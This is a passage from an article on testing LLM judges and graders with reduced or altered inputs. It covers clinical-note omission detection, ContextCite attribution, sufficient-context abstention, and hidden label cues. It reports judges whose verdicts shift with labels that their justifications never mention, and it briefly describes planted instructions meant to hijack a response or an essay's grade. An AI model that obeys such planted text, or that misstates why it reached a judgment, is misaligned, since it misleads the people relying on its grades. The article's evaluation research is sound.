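If the grader still gives 9, it is awarding three points for work that has been removed. Perhaps it never checked for a conclusion, or a strong opening raised every mark it gave. The usual objection that the shortened input is unlike anything in the model's training data is weak here, since students often run out of time and hand in unfinished essays.

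If the score falls to 6, the tester learns much less. A careful grader would give 6, but so would one that awards a point per 100 words, and so might one that penalises any text that stops abruptly. To tell the careful grader from the word counter, the tester can replace the last third with 300 words that repeat earlier points. The careful grader should still give about 6, while the word counter returns to 9.

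If a grader gives an essay the same score after its last third is removed, that is evidence of a fault only if the removed part had earned marks. If that part repeated the argument, the score should stay nearly the same, and if it contradicted the thesis, the score could rightly rise. The tester therefore has to mark the shortened essay by hand before running the grader. Scores for each criterion are more useful than a total, because a drop for the conclusion could cancel out an unjustified rise for language.

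### Missing facts in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses a test of this kind to check whether LLM judges detect omissions in medical notes, meaning facts that came up in the consultation but aren't in the note. Some doctors use software that drafts the note from the audio of the consultation. In published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. Companies often check the notes with a judge that is given both the transcript and the note.

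The researchers could not use the clinicians' own notes as an answer key, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcripts. They listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the note to match the list, and then deleted one named fact. A panel of models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed this check 44% of the time, mostly because the note mentioned the fact elsewhere or no longer read naturally. The evaluation set had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

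Eight judge designs differed in what the judge had to check, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. The middle columns below show how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than its clean version. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is chance.

| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged (%) | Clean notes flagged (%) |
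|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Each omission pair is also a reduced-input test in which the correct verdict changes. The judge in the third row gave the same score before and after the deletion in 63% of pairs, although it was instructed to check for missing information. It lowered the score in 27% of pairs and raised it in 10%.

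Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to compare. Simple remedies helped little. Explicitly telling a judge to report omissions raised its result from 0.505 to 0.556, and no gain from automatic prompt optimisation held up on new consultations. Letting the judge reason at length raised one design's result from 0.570 to 0.670.

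The weakness may be more severe in some models than in others. Two of the designs, rerun with a Gemini judge, still did much better on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But the better of the two flagged about 20% of notes with an omission while flagging at most 3.6% of clean ones, which none of the original designs had managed. The Gemini judge could not run without reasoning, so reasoning may explain some of the difference.

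### Checking one fact at a time

Detection improved when the researchers stopped asking whether anything was missing. Their pipeline turns that question into many smaller ones:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second stage removes weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious each omission would be.
3. The judge decides for each fact whether the note records it.
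4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

On consultations held out from prompt optimisation, a version without the second stage ranked the note with the omission below its clean counterpart at a rate of 0.786. The plain judge's rate was 0.570, and giving it a list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this only to 0.634. Most of the improvement therefore came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

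On the full evaluation set, the four-step pipeline and a single prompt both missed most omissions. The pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. The prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively, at about a tenth of the cost per note, but returned a score without naming the missing fact. An automatic search wrote the prompt, which has the judge list the facts before checking them, and it worked only when the judge was allowed to reason.

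They did worst on 57 notes that restated the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues count this as a failure because the restatement is usually under a different heading, where a reader may not look for it. But a judge asked whether the note records the fact would be right to say yes, so the problem is partly with the question.

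The pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour it. They reply that a separate fact-by-fact method with different prompts did about as well. Results on 261 real notes from commercial products were less encouraging. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had verified no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed, but the thresholds set on the artificial notes clearly don't carry over to real ones.

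Splitting a text into claims again gives the tester labels to hold fixed. The tester can delete the sentence that records an allergy and check that the verdict on the allergy changes while the others stay the same. This assumes that the list of claims is complete and that quality can be divided into claims. The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content (0.661) because an invented examination doesn't remove any fact from the list. Coherence can't be divided into claims, since an essay can contain every required point in a confusing order.

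### Score tolerances and expected rewards

A simpler approach is to keep the overall score and treat two scores as the same if they differ by no more than a tolerance $\delta$:

$$|f(r(x)) - f(x)| \leq \delta.$$

The tester can estimate how much the score varies by chance by grading the same text several times. But a difference too small to distinguish from chance can still matter, as it does for the clinical notes. When Fox and colleagues averaged the pipeline's verdicts into a score between 0 and 1, clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. With a tolerance of 0.05, the tester would usually treat the two as equal, even if the missing fact was a drug allergy. On the held-out notes, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, with equally few false alarms.

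TRACE compares expected rewards, so it doesn't have to determine whether two outputs are the same, but it assumes that the reward is meaningful for an unfinished answer. For essays, the reward usually comes from a grader. If that grader ignores missing conclusions, an unfinished essay will earn nearly full marks, and the tester can't tell whether the writer found a shortcut or the grader relies on one.

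### Rationales for single tokens

A language model writes its output one token at a time, and each token can serve as a label. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the rationale for a token $y_t$ as the smallest set $S$ of earlier tokens from which the model would still choose $y_t$:

$$\arg\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'} p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t.$$

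This is a sufficient input subset for one token, except that the token must be the model's top choice instead of meeting a threshold. Unlike backward selection, the search starts with no context and repeatedly adds the token that most increases the probability of $y_t$, until $y_t$ becomes the top choice. In a sentence about a court ruling on the death penalty, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

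GPT-2 normally sees complete contexts, and its predictions from scattered words can be absurd. Given only the word "the", anywhere except at the start of the text, it predicted another "the". Vafa and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning the model on texts with random words missing, which did not harm its predictions from full contexts. But as with other training on reduced inputs, the tester then explains a modified model rather than the original.

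The test passages named a country, added an irrelevant aside and then led up to the name of the capital, or did the same with other word pairs. The method's rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the best competing method, and always contained the decisive earlier word. But 57% also included part of the aside, although the model made the same prediction without it. A rationale can therefore include words that the model didn't need.

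The most interesting token in a judge's output is usually the score. If the judge writes its reasoning first, the rationale for "7" may consist of the judge's own words, "a solid essay that deserves a seven", which doesn't show what in the essay led to the score. The tester would then have to trace those words back to the essay. A 300-token critique has 300 rationales, one for each token, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one explanation of the judgment.

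### Attributing a fixed text to its context

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid comparing outputs by keeping the original response and measuring how likely the model would have been to write it from a reduced context. Let $C$ be the context, $Q$ the question and $R$ the response. The vector $v$ has a 1 for each context sentence the tester keeps and a 0 for each one the tester deletes. The method then works as follows:

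1. Choose random vectors $v$, each of which deletes about half of the sentences.
2. For each one, compute $f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$, the probability of the original response given the remaining sentences.
3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear model that predicts them from $v$, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its attribution score.

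The response analyzed can also be a single statement from a longer text. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the response more than deleting those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity in meaning.

Deleting random groups of sentences also helps when the context is redundant. Suppose the log-odds of a response are 2 if either of two sentences remains and −2 if both are missing. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. Averaged over random deletions, the log-odds are 2 when a given one of these sentences is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear model without the penalty gives each sentence a weight of 2. The model correctly predicts a drop of 4 when both are missing, but wrongly predicts a drop of 2 when only one is.

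ContextCite finds the sentences that caused a statement, which may not be the ones that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the method should identify the misread sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context meant to take over the response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text highest more than 95% of the time. They didn't test judges, but the same approach might find an instruction in an essay to award full marks.

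The method requires the model's token probabilities, and it measures the probability of one exact wording. Deleting a sentence may make that wording unlikely even if the model would make the same point in other words. The method is also not very informative about comments such as "the essay never replies to objections". No sentence in the essay is the source of that complaint, so every sentence may score low even if the judge read the whole essay carefully.

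### Asking whether the material suffices

The tester can also check whether a model recognises that it has too little information. Joren, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Sufficient Context* (2024), using systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. They call a context sufficient if some plausible answer, even a false one, follows from the information in it. If the question is where Bob was born, a context that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. Adding that all her children were born there makes it sufficient.

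The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label many cases, and it agreed with people on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then checked whether models answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. When simple text matching couldn't determine whether an answer matched the reference, they used a language model, so this method also depends on a judge of whether two answers are equivalent.

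Providing documents made the models less willing to decline:

| Model | Declined without documents (%) | Declined with documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

Some of this drop is appropriate, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of these cases. Some questions allowed only yes or no, and sometimes the model could answer without the documents or fill a gap in them. A correct answer from insufficient material therefore doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut, and the same is true of multiple-choice items whose question is missing.

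An abstention test suits open-ended grading because the tester knows the right response without comparing two free texts. If the tester says that the last third of an essay is missing, a good judge should grade the language and decline to grade the conclusion. If the tester doesn't say so, the judge should treat the essay as unfinished and lower the score. The test requires a grader that can decline, whereas a standard reward model always returns a number. It also measures only whether the judge detects missing material, and a judge that does may still use the material poorly when nothing is missing. Joren and colleagues studied only question answering and note that sufficiency may work differently for summaries.

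### Inserted cues when nothing can be removed

If any deletion would damage the text, the tester can leave it whole and compare its scores under right and wrong prompts, but this tests only the use of the prompt. The tester can also add a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two texts. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a collection of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. After the texts, they added labels that dated one to 2025 and the other to 1950, or that named their supposed sources. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

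They measured a verdict shift rate and a cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of the judge's written justifications that mention the label. The paper defines the shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels trade places, but calculates a net difference instead. For labels $a$ and $b$, it is

$$P(\text{first text chosen} \mid a, b) - P(\text{first text chosen} \mid b, a).$$

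GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when that explanation was labeled 2025 and 42% when it was labeled 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. Changes in opposite directions cancel in this calculation. If 20 verdicts in 100 move toward the newer label and 20 move away from it, the shift is zero although 40 verdicts changed.

Both judges also favoured texts with a human label over those with an AI label, by 4 to 6 points on explanations and 16 to 22 on stories. No justification mentioned any of the labels.

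Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. These are results on the stories:

| Judge | Shift toward "2025" (points) | Justifications mentioning the date (%) | Shift toward "educated" (points) | Justifications mentioning education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
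| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

The larger shifts are convincing evidence that the labels affected these judges, all of which now have successors. The smaller shifts are harder to interpret because the papers don't report the number of flips. A shift of 7 points could come from seven flips in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance, or from 27 flips one way and 20 the other, which easily could.

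This also weakens the finding that gender labels had almost no effect. The net shifts ranged from about −6 to +4 points, but flips in opposite directions could cancel out and leave a small net shift. The two papers aren't independent either. They share three authors and both datasets, and report identical date shifts for GPT-4o.

Acknowledgment is a poor guide to whether a judge used a cue. On the explanations, 46% of Qwen3's justifications mentioned ethnicity, but its verdicts shifted by only 3 points, while Llama 3's verdicts shifted by 37 points on the date and its justifications never mentioned it. The acknowledgment rate also includes verdicts that the label may not have influenced, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge. Some of these cues also aren't clearly irrelevant. A scientific explanation dated 1950 may well be out of date, so preferring a newer one is easier to defend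 than preferring the newer of two stories.

Like the inserted apologies, these labels test only for cues that someone thought to try. A judge that ignores gender labels may still favour texts that mention a famous university or contain many headings.

Splicing random sentences from high-scoring essays into weaker ones would reduce the guesswork, as it would for refusals in safety classifiers. But it would miss a preference for length or a certain paragraph order, because no single sentence carries either cue.
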